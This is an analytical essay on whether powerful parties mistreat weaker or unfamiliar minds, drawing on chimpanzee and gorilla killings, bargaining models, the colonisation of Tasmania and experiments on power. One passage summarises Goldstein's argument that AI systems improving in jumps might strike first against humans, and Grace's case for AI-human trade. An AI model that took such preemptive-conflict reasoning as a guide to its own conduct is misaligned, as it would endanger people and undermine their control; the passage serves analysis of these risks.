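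Buchanan and Powell point out that evoconservatives conflate several claims. Evoconservatives might mean that inclusivist morality never works in practice, that it cannot last, that it has reached its limit, or merely that it will meet resistance. Buchanan and Powell largely accept that it will meet resistance, but reply that we cannot tell from this whether any particular reform will fail.

Buchanan (2020), in *Précis*, a summary of his later book *Our Moral Fate*, adds that pessimists confuse the moral mind with the way it has usually been expressed. He argues that there was no single ancestral environment and that pressure towards tribalism varied from place to place. Humans later became so good at reshaping their surroundings that they could still reproduce successfully while showing moral concern that brought them no reproductive benefit. He calls this surplus reproductive success, and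 uses it to help explain why some people now care about animals that can never cooperate with them.

Trade and intermarriage are strong evidence against a fixed drive to attack all outsiders, because neither could have lasted if every meeting led to a fight. They are much weaker evidence against a standing preference for one's own group, because people can favour their own group and still trade profitably with others. On the evidence so far, this favouritism looks fairly constant, while violence towards outsiders seems to vary.

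An evoconservative could accept all this and remain pessimistic. By Buchanan's own account, inclusivist moralities have significantly affected law and behaviour for only about three hundred years, and only in some societies. Those centuries were unusually prosperous. If famine, epidemic or war will eventually return, a conditional disposition also leads to repeated violence, though with longer intervals of peace. A weaker party's safety would then depend on how long those intervals last and whether it could survive one outbreak of violence.

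### What if the hostility is learned?

The philosopher of biology Ellen Clarke thinks that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the evoconservatives by treating tribalism as partly innate, even though they reject the idea that it is inflexible. In *The Space Between*, Clarke (2019) argues that the evidence fits learning just as well. A trait can be universal without being innate, as cooking is. By age three, a child has had plenty of time to notice that help usually comes from people who look like its family. Children also hear adults talk about rival groups, and they could learn from language itself to assign people to fixed kinds.

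Clarke draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that adults organise children's surroundings so thoroughly that moral development can be reliable without being genetically inherited. Sterelny also disputes the evoconservative history. Buchanan and Powell report that he thinks cooperation came first and made war possible, and that he doubts ancestral humans, who hunted by running prey to exhaustion, often fought one another. They reply that wolves and spotted hyenas hunt the same way and still fight violently with rival groups.

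If Clarke and Sterelny are right, premise 2 is weaker than Buchanan and Powell suggest. Past violence would then be evidence about traditions, and a tradition can disappear without any genetic change. But a tradition can also persist for generations, as the honour culture of the American South did, so learned hostility may be hard to remove.

Clarke also proposes a different origin for morality. Human infants are helpless for an unusually long time, yet hunter-gatherer women give birth every two to three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees. Mothers probably needed help from grandmothers, older children and other members of the group. Morality might have begun with this shared care, rather than with men at war, and then spread outwards. Clarke presents this account as consistent with the evidence but not proven by it. She also grants that morality with this origin could still be parochial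 and conditional, because mothers can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens a child. Her account would therefore change our view of the past more than our forecast of how a species will treat weaker or unfamiliar minds.

A water flea's form is set during a short period of development and then stays fixed for life. *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* (Buchanan and Powell, 2016) describes exclusivist morality as a response to threats that people detect during development. In a footnote about the flea, which is her most useful point for forecasting, Clarke says she thinks the theory would work better if this morality could switch on and off throughout a person's life. If childhood fixes the response, adults who grew up in safety should stay tolerant through a crisis, and any rise in intolerance should appear a generation later. But a frightened population could turn on its neighbours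 within weeks if adults can switch. Wartime propaganda works on adults, which favours Clarke's version. The virgin female mice that attack pups after three hours without food show that some animals can switch this quickly.

### Scarcity is not a universal trigger

Competition for scarce resources is one of the main cues in Buchanan and Powell's theory, so violence should be more common where resources are scarce. *Subsistence strategy mediates ecological drivers of human violence* tested this in 53 populations around the world. The researchers measured how productive the land was by the rate of plant growth within 50 kilometres of each population, and how patchy it was by the variation in that rate.

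As expected, farmers were most violent where the land was poor and its resources were concentrated in patches. But foragers were most violent on productive, uniform land, as were horticulturalists, who combine foraging with small-scale farming. The environment explained only about 8 per cent of the variation in violence when the analysis ignored how people made their living, and 34 per cent when it was included.

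The researchers suggest that farmers and mobile foragers fight for different rewards. Farmers can store food, own land and pass on wealth, so they can use resources taken by force to marry and gain status. Mobile foragers cannot accumulate much, so they fight directly for status, mates and allies, and rich land gives them the spare energy to do it. Evidence from prehistoric California supports this explanation, because foragers there who stored privately owned food followed the farmers' pattern. The researchers doubt that starvation is the usual motive, because it would drive people of every age and both sexes to fight, and most fighters are young men.

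The comparison has a serious weakness. The farmers are in the study's database of skeletal injuries and everyone else is in its database of violent deaths, so the type of evidence changes along with the way of life. The researchers argue that differences between the measures should affect the overall level of violence and not its relationship to the land. That is plausible, but the database of violent deaths covers only 19 of the 53 populations, and a set this small could give a misleading trend. The researchers also used satellite data from 2000 to 2015 to rank land that people had farmed centuries earlier, assuming that the ranking of regions has stayed much the same.

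Even though it is tentative, the reversal counts against the view that scarcity was the ancestral trigger, because human ancestors were foragers for most of their history. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly had already argued that surplus made war possible, since only a society with plenty can get by with enemies next door. Buchanan and Powell discuss his view and question some of its assumptions. The result is compatible with their broader theory, because threats and disease could still act as cues, but we can't safely predict that ending scarcity would stop violence in every kind of society.

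Scarcity seems to affect homicide rates in modern industrial societies. *US homicide rates increase when resources are scarce and unequally distributed* (McCool and Codding, 2023) compared all 50 US states across 18 of the years between 1990 and 2020. Homicide rates were highest where poverty and income inequality were both high, and the model that combined the two explained about 47 per cent of the variation. In 2020, when homicide rose in 46 states, poverty rose in 38 and inequality in 35. McCool and Codding treat homicide as a capacity that people use or don't use depending on what they stand to gain.

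The claim that deprivation is sufficient for homicide to rise goes too far. A correlation across states cannot establish that, and the model left out other possible causes, such as gun ownership. The 900 data points are also less informative than they look, because the same states appear year after year. Still, a society can be rich on average while many of its members compete for very little, so anyone predicting that a wealthy civilisation will be peaceful has to consider how it shares its wealth. Homicide within a society is also an imperfect guide to how that society would treat a weaker one.

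### The mountain gorillas

Mountain gorillas are a difficult case for both the fixed-drive view and the claim that only threat and scarcity trigger aggression. They eat at least 55 kinds of plant, many of them available all year, and few wild primates face less competition for food. Most groups have a single adult male. When two groups meet, the males usually display and chase one another, but few encounters end in serious injury.

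Many gorilla groups in the Virunga mountains grew during the 1990s and kept more of their males, though nobody has fully explained why. About a quarter of the population came to live in groups with three or more adult males. In *Observations of severe and lethal coalitionary attacks in wild mountain gorillas*, Rosenbaum, Vecellio and Stoinski (2016) describe three attacks by such groups in Rwanda after this change. Researchers had studied these gorillas since 1967 without publishing any account of a similar attack.

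In October 2004 a solitary male called Inshuti approached a group of 26. About fifty minutes later, observers heard screaming and saw three males catch him and pin his arms and legs. The rest of the group, including juveniles, ran in and bit, kicked and hit him for three or four minutes. Then they all stopped, walked away and calmly began to feed. Inshuti survived that attack and another in 2013, when a group of nine held him down for about a minute. In 2010 a group of 42 attacked a different solitary male repeatedly over 18 minutes. Staff later found the body of a male called Bikwi nearby, with injuries that matched the attack.

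Food cannot explain these attacks, since one extra male was no threat to the group's supply. Danger partly explains them, because solitary males sometimes kill infants, and fights with them had killed three leading males in the three years before the article appeared. But solitary males had been dangerous long before the 1990s. The change was that a group now had enough males to overwhelm an outsider at little risk to each attacker. Rosenbaum and colleagues therefore think such attacks require groups with several males, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would suggest.

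Three incidents are a small sample, especially since Inshuti was the victim in two of them, and the researchers cannot rule out that something about him provoked the groups. Trackers also recalled similar attacks in the 1990s, but those too happened during or after the change in group structure. Earlier observers are not very likely to have missed attacks, because staff followed the gorillas all day until the early 1990s, and only about six hours a day later. Numbers alone cannot explain the attacks either, since most encounters still ended without serious harm.

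If the researchers are right about the role of numbers, a gorilla group that gains an advantage may become more dangerous without facing any new threat. That makes a conditional disposition less reassuring than the water flea example suggests, since a flea stays unarmoured when it senses no predators. Superiority would trigger a disposition that responds to opportunity, so the forecast depends on which cues matter as well as on whether the disposition is conditional.

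The change was also far too fast for natural selection to have produced a new disposition, since perhaps a decade passed between the new group structure and the first documented attack. Either the gorillas already had a disposition that their old groups gave them no chance to express, or they combined existing tendencies, such as protecting infants and joining in when companions fight. Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest something like this for the juveniles and the females without infants, who had little obvious reason to take part. New conditions can therefore bring out behaviour that selection never specifically favoured in those conditions.

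Someone reviewing the Rwandan records in 1990 could reasonably have concluded that mountain gorillas do not attack outside males in groups, because more than twenty years of observation included no documented case. A record from a single set of conditions, whether peaceful or violent, may not show how a species behaves under others.

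## How a power advantage changes conduct

The Rwandan gorillas began joining together to attack lone males only after their groups had enough males to do so at little risk. Premise 3, that superiority removes the risks that held aggression back, predicts this sort of change. The premise concerns only risks, however, and a party that could attack safely may still have nothing to gain.

Superiority, the ability to impose one's will on another party at little risk, can be local and brief. Two chimpanzee communities may be evenly matched overall, but eight males from one are superior to a lone male from the other until his companions arrive. Similarly, an empire can be far stronger than the people it is displacing and still be unable to protect one of its own shepherds in his hut.

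### Killing when it is safe

According to the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, animals kill rivals when superior numbers make the attack easy and safe. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012), in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers*, give two conditions under which selection should favour such killing. Groups must defend territories, so that weakening a neighbouring group brings food or mates. Their members must also travel in parties of varying size, so that a large party sometimes meets a very small one.

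When two parties of chimpanzees with several males each meet, they scream, charge and retreat, sometimes for 45 minutes or more, but rarely touch. When several males catch a lone male, some hold him down while the others beat and bite him. Victims have suffered broken bones and castration, but observers have seen nothing worse than scratches on the killers.

In *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies*, Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014) compiled records from a combined 426 years of observation of 18 chimpanzee communities. They found 152 killings, 99 of them observed or inferred with some confidence. In 62 of those 99, the victim came from another community. The attacking party in these cases typically had nine males. The researchers knew the numbers on both sides in 30 cases, and the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of 8 to 1. The ratios ranged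 from 1 to 1 up to 32 to 1, so killing without an advantage in numbers does happen, but it is unusual.

Lanchester's square law, from military theory, helps explain why the ratio matters so much. It states that a side's fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers, because each extra fighter adds an attacker and also gives the enemy one more target. If equally good fighters fought to the finish, the larger side would lose about a quarter of its fighters at three against two, but less than 1 per cent at eight against one. Wilson, Britton and Franks found in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle* that a model based on this law predicted when chimpanzees would enter a contest.

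In playback experiments, researchers broadcast a strange male's call to chimpanzees from a hidden speaker. The review *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* reports that parties approached only if they included at least three adult males. Models suggest that chimpanzees join a contest once they outnumber the other side by about 1.5 to 1. The ratio in killings is typically 8 to 1, so chimpanzees may be willing to confront a rival with a much smaller advantage than they usually have when they kill one.

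To learn how often a large advantage leads to killing, researchers need records of encounters in which nobody died as well as records of killings. Martínez-Íñigo, Baas and colleagues (2021), in *Intercommunity interactions and killings in central chimpanzees*, recorded 16 encounters between a chimpanzee community in Gabon and its neighbours over two and a half years. Four consisted only of calls, nine of displays and chases, one of a physical fight, and two ended in killings. Much larger parties carried out both killings. In one, eight adults and adolescents met a single male.

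But the same community had a similar advantage on two other occasions, five against one male and fifteen against a male and a female with a juvenile, and neither side touched the other. The strangers fled each time, probably because they saw the human observers, so these cases are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. *Group-level cooperation in chimpanzees is shaped by strong social ties* counted 491 encounters between groups in the Taï forest and found lethal aggression in about 1 per cent, with no fully grown victims. Killing was rare at Taï even when its communities were larger and more crowded than they are now.

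Wilson and colleagues also describe attackers who took an infant from its mother and killed it but let the mother go, although they seemed able to kill her too. A large advantage is therefore close to necessary for chimpanzees to kill an adult, but far from sufficient.

The pattern isn't universal among primates either. Game theory predicts harder fighting between groups of similar size, because neither can easily tell which would win. *Close encounters of the friendly kind*, a review of peaceful encounters between primate groups, notes that some studies support this prediction, while in other species fights escalate when one side has the advantage. Evenly matched groups can therefore be dangerous to each other too.

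Wrangham and Glowacki say that people judge the safety of an attack by weapons, terrain and cultural norms about homicide, as well as by how many people are on each side. A man who could easily kill a stranger may still expect his own group to punish him for it, and that punishment is part of the risk.

### Attack, trade or leave alone

A simple model shows how these losses combine with other considerations. Suppose a strong party can attack a weaker one, trade with it or leave it alone. An attack has probability p of winning a prize worth V, but the attacker loses c either way, so the expected value of attacking is pV − c. Trade is worth T, and leaving the weaker party alone is worth 0. The strong party ignores the weaker one's losses and chooses the option worth most to itself. The numbers below are illustrative.

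| Situation | p | V | c | T | Value of attack | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.5 | 100 | 60 | 30 | −10 | Trade |
| Large lead | 0.99 | 100 | 5 | 30 | 94 | Attack |
| Overwhelming lead, prize worth a little | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | Attack |
| Overwhelming lead, prize almost worthless | 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.05 | Leave alone |
| Overwhelming lead, weak still useful | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.9 | Trade |

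Only the balance of power differs between the first two rows, yet the best choice changes from trade to attack without either party becoming more aggressive or less moral. If p and c change together at a steady rate, attack becomes a better choice than trade about two fifths of the way from parity to the large lead, when the strong party has a 69 per cent chance of winning. The last three rows all describe an overwhelming lead, but each has a different best choice, so a larger advantage alone is not enough for premise 3 to support the conclusion.

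The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney applied similar reasoning to land disputes between settlers and Native Americans in a 1994 article. According to The American Conservative's account of their work, disputes should turn violent more often if better weapons make fighting easier, and the parties should bargain more if clear land rights make negotiation easier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* reports that treaties were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, but that warfare became the usual way of settling disputes as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* connects the change to the standing army formed during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Before then, settlers who wanted land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Afterwards soldiers did the fighting, so the people who gained the land no longer bore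 most of the burden.

The army cannot be the whole explanation if the change began around 1830. Settlers were also becoming more numerous, which raised both their chance of winning and their demand for land. A treaty is not always evidence of peaceful exchange. *The elasticity of force* (Wood, 1992) concluded that the US government used its superior military strength to reduce the prices it paid for Native American land. In the model, a threat of attack can increase T at the weaker side's expense.

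The philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model of war in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025). Two parties dispute a pot of resources worth 1, and war would destroy a fraction d of it. If the first party would win with probability p, it expects p(1 − d) from war and the other expects (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful division always leaves an extra d for them to share. If the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the pot, each side expects 0.4 from war, and both do better under any split that gives each more than 0.4.

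If p is 0.99 and war would destroy only 5 per cent of what is at stake, the strong party expects about 0.94 from war and the weak party less than 0.01. Both would still gain from a deal, but the strong party would take at least 94 per cent of everything. Bargaining can therefore prevent bloodshed and still leave the weak party subjugated. As war becomes less destructive, d shrinks towards zero and both parties have less reason to make a deal. Goldstein limits his analysis to parties of roughly comparable power and says that such models do not apply to people stepping on anthills.

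### When the lead is overwhelming

In *Too Damned Quiet?*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2011) disputes the common argument that we needn't fear aliens because a civilisation able to reach Earth would be too advanced to need anything here. He argues that great empires have often taken an interest in small and unpromising territories precisely because their technology made conquest easy. Even if the rewards didn't justify sending an interstellar fleet, Kent asks whether they might be enough for "three bored undergraduate Sirians" with borrowed laboratory equipment and a holiday to fill.

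Both sides of this argument take p to be close to 1 in the model. They disagree about whether V, the value of the prize, or c, the cost of attacking, falls faster as a civilisation advances. Attacking beats leaving the weak alone whenever V is greater than c, however small both have become. If technology brings c close to zero first, curiosity or a small gain is enough motive to attack. If it makes the prize worthless first, the strong have no reason to attack.

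Human empires are weak evidence on this point, because their members wanted land, metals and labour that they could not make. A civilisation that can build what it needs from any lump of rock should value an inhabited planet only for what it offers beyond the nearest uninhabited one. That extra value might be tiny, but it might be large if the civilisation wants the life itself. Kent suggests that such a civilisation could re-engineer a whole ecosystem for its own purposes.

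His example of the undergraduates is better at showing who decides whether to attack. A civilisation may contain many groups that could each carry out an attack, and the danger to the weak comes from the group with the strongest motive. If 100 groups each had an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack would be about 63 per cent. The civilisation might therefore be dangerous to Earth even if, as a whole, it needed nothing from it. However, the example assumes that nobody supervises the students. If their own society would punish them, c includes that punishment and may be high even though the victims cannot resist.

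Kent also finds little support in the last few thousand years on Earth for the hope that advanced species will have learned to cooperate. He expects any species with significant resources to have kept a powerful urge to live and multiply. That urge explains why a species would want resources, but not why it would prefer to take them by force when it could trade or use an empty planet.

### When trade protects the weak

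People who doubt that a far superior AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that they misunderstand why. Ants could do plenty of work that people would pay for, such as clearing pipes, chasing other insects off crops or delivering glue to a crack in a wall. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 worth of sugar a day and clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5, well below the price of human cleaning. People cannot take this work by force, since killing the ants would yield only some dirt and a few crumbs.

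Grace thinks the obstacle to trading with ants is communication. People can't tell ants what to do or promise them a reward, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems and humans can talk to each other, so they would not face this obstacle. Trade would need very little shared understanding. If people could tell ants that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain.

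As Grace points out, a weak party can still be useful. In the model's terms, T can stay above zero however large the gap in power becomes, and the last row of the table shows that even a small T protects the weak if the prize is even smaller. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do at some point, and T would then fall. But she doubts that this has to happen when AI becomes very powerful.

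Communication also makes coercion possible. Nobody can threaten an ant into cleaning a pipe, but slave owners forced people to work by threatening them in words they understood. Offering ants honey for their work would resemble this if the alternative were poison, because the ants would be working partly to stay alive. Trade protects the weak best when they have something that force would destroy or could not extract, such as willing and inventive work, and when the land they live on isn't worth more to the strong than that work. An ant colony that cleaned floors for $5 a day would still be at risk if it nested where someone wanted to build a house.

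### Attacks made out of fear

A party makes a preventive attack because it expects its rival to grow stronger. Victory wins the prize, V, and also removes the threat that the weaker party might later inflict a loss of F. Attacking is therefore better than trading when p(V + F) − c is greater than T. At parity, in the first row of the table, F would have to exceed 80 for attacking to be better.

Goldstein explains why the two sides often cannot avoid this by negotiating. Suppose they bargain twice, each time over a pot worth 1. The stronger party has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war today but only a 30 per cent chance later. War destroys a fifth of whatever is at stake, and the winner of a war today keeps what is left of both pots. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 2, or 1.28, to the stronger party. The weaker party could offer the whole of the first pot to prevent war. But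 once it has grown strong, it will have no reason to concede more than 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24, the value of a later war to its rival. Even then, the stronger party would get only 1.24 in total from peace, so it attacks.

A promise of 0.3 in the second round would have prevented the war and left both sides better off, but nobody could enforce it. Goldstein therefore treats shifts in power as a problem of commitment. He thinks sudden shifts are especially dangerous because gradual ones leave time to adjust the terms. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor and the view of some historians that Germany went to war in 1914 to stop Russia from growing stronger. He expects the same problem between humans and AI systems of roughly human ability, because AI may improve quickly and in jumps. Humans would then be the declining party with the motive to strike first, although the AI systems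 might anticipate this and strike before them.

Fear of this kind changes what premise 3 predicts. A party with a large but shrinking lead has both the means and the motive to attack preventively, which a party with a permanent lead has no need to do. Kent describes a variant in which the weak never become dangerous themselves. In a galaxy with predators, a cautious civilisation might destroy a noisy neighbour to stop it from drawing their attention to the area. Being stronger than its neighbour would not reassure the civilisation, because the threat comes from the predators.

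### What power does to people

In the model, the strong party's motives are fixed, but having power might change them. Psychologists and economists have tested this mostly with small groups of students.

In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis, *Dictator Games*, combined 616 versions of the experiment. Dictators gave away 28 per cent of the money on average, and about 36 per cent gave nothing. In the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse the offer, proposers typically offer around 40 per cent. People therefore give less when the weaker player has no veto, but most still give something.

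How people use power also depends heavily on the choices available to them. In a dictator game, John List (2007) let some dictators take money from the other player as well as give it. The share who gave anything fell from 71 per cent in the ordinary game to 10 per cent when they could take up to five dollars. Each version had only a few dozen dictators, but Nicholas Bardsley independently found a similar change. Much of the generosity in the standard game may reflect what people think the situation calls for, and generosity of that kind would give the weak little protection if the situation changed.

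In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues varied leaders' power by giving some more followers and a wider choice of payments than others. Leaders could enrich themselves by choosing payments that reduced the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, both kinds of extra power made this more common. In the second experiment, with 240 participants, people who scored high on honesty behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power over time. These are among the better experiments because the samples are fairly large and real money was at stake.

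Studies that only make people feel powerful have a worse replication record. Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked 57 students to recall having power or being subject to it, then draw an E on their own foreheads. Those who recalled having power were more likely to draw it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to others, which the researchers took as a sign of neglecting other people's perspectives. *Many Labs 3* (2016), a replication project at 20 universities with a far larger sample, found essentially no effect.

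The evidence on dehumanisation, or seeing others as less than fully human, is also thin. David Kipnis (1972) made 28 students managers of workers in a simulated business. Those who controlled pay and dismissal thought less of their workers and wanted more distance from them. Albert Bandura and colleagues (1975) had 72 students give what they believed were electric shocks, and the students chose stronger shocks when they had overheard someone call the recipients animals. This shows that dehumanising language can increase cruelty, but not that power produces such language. The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which student guards abused student prisoners, adds little because the organisers had coached the guards. In a 2001 study of 15 men, filmed by the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority and the prisoners overthrew them.

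Accountability seems to restrain people with power, though the laboratory evidence is mixed. Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues (1994) ran dictator games in which even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, and around 60 per cent of the 77 dictators gave nothing. But Franziska Barmettler, Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder (2012) compared games with and without this secrecy and found no significant difference. Being observed by a researcher is also a mild form of accountability, and a colonist who might hang for murder has a much stronger reason to hold back.

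### Tasmania, 1803 to 1847

The British settlement of Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, ended with the Aboriginal population almost destroyed. The settlers' conduct changed greatly within thirty years, far too short a time for natural selection to have altered their biology.

The first colonists landed in Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there. The government in London told the settlement's leaders to make sure everyone lived in "amity and kindness" with them and to punish violence. In May 1804 soldiers at Risdon Cove fired on a large Aboriginal party, and historians still dispute whether they killed a handful of people or dozens. But general war did not break out for about twenty years. James Boyce's *Van Diemen's Land* (2008) describes a small colony that lived largely by hunting kangaroo and grazing stock on open land, and often coexisted with Aboriginal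 people. Sealers on the coast traded dogs and flour for skins. Colonists abducted Aboriginal women and children during this period, but most colonists had no need to drive anyone off the land.

Demand for land then rose steeply. Between 1817 and 1824 the number of colonists grew from about 2,000 to more than 12,000, and the government granted large estates to settlers with capital. By 1830 there were over 23,000 colonists and about a million sheep. The best pasture was also where Aboriginal people hunted, so V had increased. Trade was worth little to a sheep farmer, who could get labour from convicts.

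In *The Black War* (2014), the historian Nicholas Clements describes how Aboriginal bands in Tasmania raided isolated huts by day, while colonists crept up on Aboriginal camps by night, guided by campfires. Each side attacked when the other was most vulnerable, as the imbalance-of-power hypothesis would predict. More than 200 colonists died, and Clements estimates that colonists killed about 600 Aboriginal people in eastern Tasmania. Keith Windschuttle, in *The Fabrication of Aboriginal History* (2002), accepted only about 120 killings of Aboriginal people as adequately documented, but colonists who killed in remote places had good reason not to record it.

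George Arthur, lieutenant-governor of Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania), declared martial law in 1828 and offered rewards for captured Aboriginal people in 1830. Later that year, some 2,200 men formed a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people out. They captured two and killed two. The British Empire was far more powerful than the people it was fighting, but much of the escalation came from frontier colonists who felt frightened and vulnerable.

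Colonists who killed Aboriginal people faced little risk of legal punishment. Successive governors condemned attacks on Aboriginal people, and Arthur's government distributed picture boards that showed a colonist being hanged for murdering an Aboriginal man. But the courts hanged four Aboriginal men in 1825 and 1826, and no colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. Many attacks happened far from any magistrate, and Aboriginal witnesses could not give sworn evidence.

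Land, fear and weak enforcement fit the timing of the killing well, but their effects are hard to separate from those of power itself. The first landing party numbered only 49, and the few hundred colonists of 1804 were still too few to conquer the island, so some of the early restraint may have been weakness. Someone who thinks dominance drives behaviour could argue that the settlers had always been willing to take everything and only needed the numbers. The best reply is that many of them had little use for the interior until sheep made it valuable, and that London ordered the protection of its inhabitants but never paid to enforce the order. Nobody can know how much killing real enforcement would have prevented.

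By the early 1830s the surviving Aboriginal people had lost their land and posed no threat, and the shooting had largely stopped, as the model would predict. George Augustus Robinson, a negotiator employed by the government, persuaded most of them to surrender, and the colony sent about 200 into exile on Flinders Island. Disease and poor conditions still killed most of the exiles, and only 47 were left when the government closed the settlement in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with the sealers, and others from Fanny Cochrane Smith, who was born at the Flinders Island settlement.

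## Whether unfamiliar minds are treated worse

British colonists and Aboriginal Tasmanians were least familiar with each other in 1803, but general war broke out only about twenty years later, after many of them had met and traded. That timing fits poorly with the part of premise 4 that concerns unfamiliar minds, though the early colonists also had less power and less reason to attack. Cases in which only unfamiliarity or only hostility is present make better tests.

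### Unfamiliar, out-group or mindless

A being is unfamiliar to people who have little experience of it. They may also treat it as part of an out-group, or judge that it has no mind or that its mind lacks something important, such as the capacity to suffer. These three conditions don't always occur together. A newborn baby is a stranger, but its family counts it as a member immediately. In a civil war, a man's enemies may include neighbours he has known for years. An angler may have watched trout all his life and still believe that they feel no pain.

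People can treat members of an out-group worse even when they are not strangers. Henri Tajfel and colleagues (1971) divided schoolboys who already knew one another into two groups, supposedly by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each boy then shared out money between others, identified only by a code number and a group. Most favoured their own group, and many accepted less money for it in order to widen its lead over the other group. But when Amélie Mummendey and colleagues (1992) asked people to share out bursts of unpleasant noise, the favouritism mostly disappeared, which suggests that people are more willing to deny an out-group a benefit than to harm it.

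Othering means treating outsiders as all alike and as inferior or threatening by nature, and using that supposed nature as a reason to withhold protection from them. The term owes much to the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir, who argued in 1949 that men had defined women as "the Other". Othering is easier when the outsiders are unfamiliar, because someone who has met few of them has little experience to contradict a stereotype. But unfamiliarity isn't required, since Nazi propaganda also worked on people who had lived beside Jewish neighbours all their lives.

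Denying that someone has a full mind seems to encourage some kinds of harm but not others. Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham (2017) found that dehumanising descriptions made people more willing to harm a stranger for money, but no more willing to harm one as punishment. This makes sense because punishment and humiliation have a point only if the victim can understand them. A stronger party's beliefs about weaker minds are therefore most likely to affect its behaviour when it attacks for gain.

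### Former companions at Ngogo

In 2009, the Ngogo chimpanzees took over a neighbouring area after killing many of its inhabitants. They later attacked one another. *Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 years of observations to trace how one community became two.

For the first two decades the males hunted and patrolled together. They tended to gather in two loose clusters, Western and Central, but according to Sciency Thoughts' *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), 29 per cent of the chimpanzees changed cluster each year. Of the young born between 2004 and 2014 whose parents were known from genetic tests, 44 per cent had a mother and father from different clusters.

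On 24 June 2015 a party of Western chimpanzees heard Central chimpanzees nearby, fell quiet and ran away, and the Central party chased them. Aaron Sandel, a primatologist who was watching, said in Scientific American's *Two hundred chimpanzees are embroiled in a 'civil war'* that nobody had observed anything like it before. The two groups then avoided each other for six weeks. By 2017 they were patrolling a border through the middle of their old territory, and by 2018 the separation was complete. Over the next seven years Western chimpanzees made 24 attacks and killed at least seven mature males and 17 infants from the Central group. Another 14 adolescent and adult Central males disappeared without showing signs of illness, so the true toll may be higher.

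In 2019, the Western chimpanzees killed a male who had associated with three of his attackers before the split. They are unlikely to have forgotten him. When Laura Lewis and colleagues (2023) showed zoo chimpanzees and bonobos photographs of former companions and strangers, the apes looked longer at the companions even after years apart, in one bonobo's case after 26 years. The evidence that familiarity does not protect chimpanzees from attack comes from the killings of adult males. Attacks on infants began in 2021, so most of the infants were probably born after the split and had never lived with their killers.

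Chimpanzees also accept some strangers. Females usually leave the community of their birth at adolescence and settle in another, where they may know nobody. Males stay for life, and observers have never recorded a wild male forming a relationship with males of another community. Chimpanzees therefore seem to respond to whether another chimpanzee is a member, a rival or a possible mate, which familiarity only roughly predicts. Brooks (2026) writes in *Civil war among wild chimpanzees* that groups "exist in the minds of their members", and Sandel and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees can change their minds about who belongs.

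The researchers cannot rank the possible causes of the split because they have only one split to study. The community may have grown too large for males to maintain relationships with everyone. Other possible causes are the deaths of five adult males and one adult female in 2014, the rise of a new alpha male in 2015, and a respiratory epidemic that killed 25 chimpanzees in January 2017. One of the dead was among the last Western males to maintain ties with the Central group. The last infant with parents from both sides was conceived in March 2015, three months before the first chase, which suggests that relationships were breaking down before anyone saw hostility.

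In UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community*, Sandel suggests that personal relationships may matter more than ethnicity, religion or ideology in causing human conflict. The Ngogo split shows that chimpanzees can divide and kill former group members without ethnic, religious or ideological differences. It is weaker evidence about people, who belong to nations of millions and will never meet most of their fellow members. A shared flag or language may have to bond them as grooming bonds chimpanzees. Sandel cautions against calling the Ngogo conflict a civil war.

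The killers came from the smaller Western group, which had 10 males over the age of 12 in 2018, compared with 30 in the Central group. The killings may still fit the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, because several attackers took part each time and could outnumber the victim during the attack. Sciency Thoughts reports that closer bonds among the Western males may have made up for their smaller numbers.

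### Chimpanzees and gorillas

A gorilla's mind is less familiar to a chimpanzee than any other chimpanzee's. If unfamiliarity alone provoked attacks, meetings between the two species should regularly turn violent.

At Loango National Park in Gabon, researchers watched nine meetings between chimpanzees and gorillas from 2014 to 2018. All were peaceful, and in two the apes fed in the same trees. In 2019, the chimpanzees killed a gorilla infant in each of two attacks. *Lethal coalitionary attacks of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) on gorillas* (Southern, Deschner and Pika, 2021) describes both attacks.

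In February, 18 chimpanzees returning from deep inside a neighbouring chimpanzee group's territory met about five gorillas. The silverback, the gorilla group's mature male, charged an adolescent female chimpanzee and knocked her into the air. About nine male chimpanzees and at least one female then surrounded him, jumped on him and hit him until he retreated with the rest of his group. Afterwards, a male chimpanzee was holding a gorilla infant. Several chimpanzees inspected it, one hit it three times and another dragged it along the ground. The infant died within about 15 minutes. None of the chimpanzees ate it, and an adolescent female played with the body.

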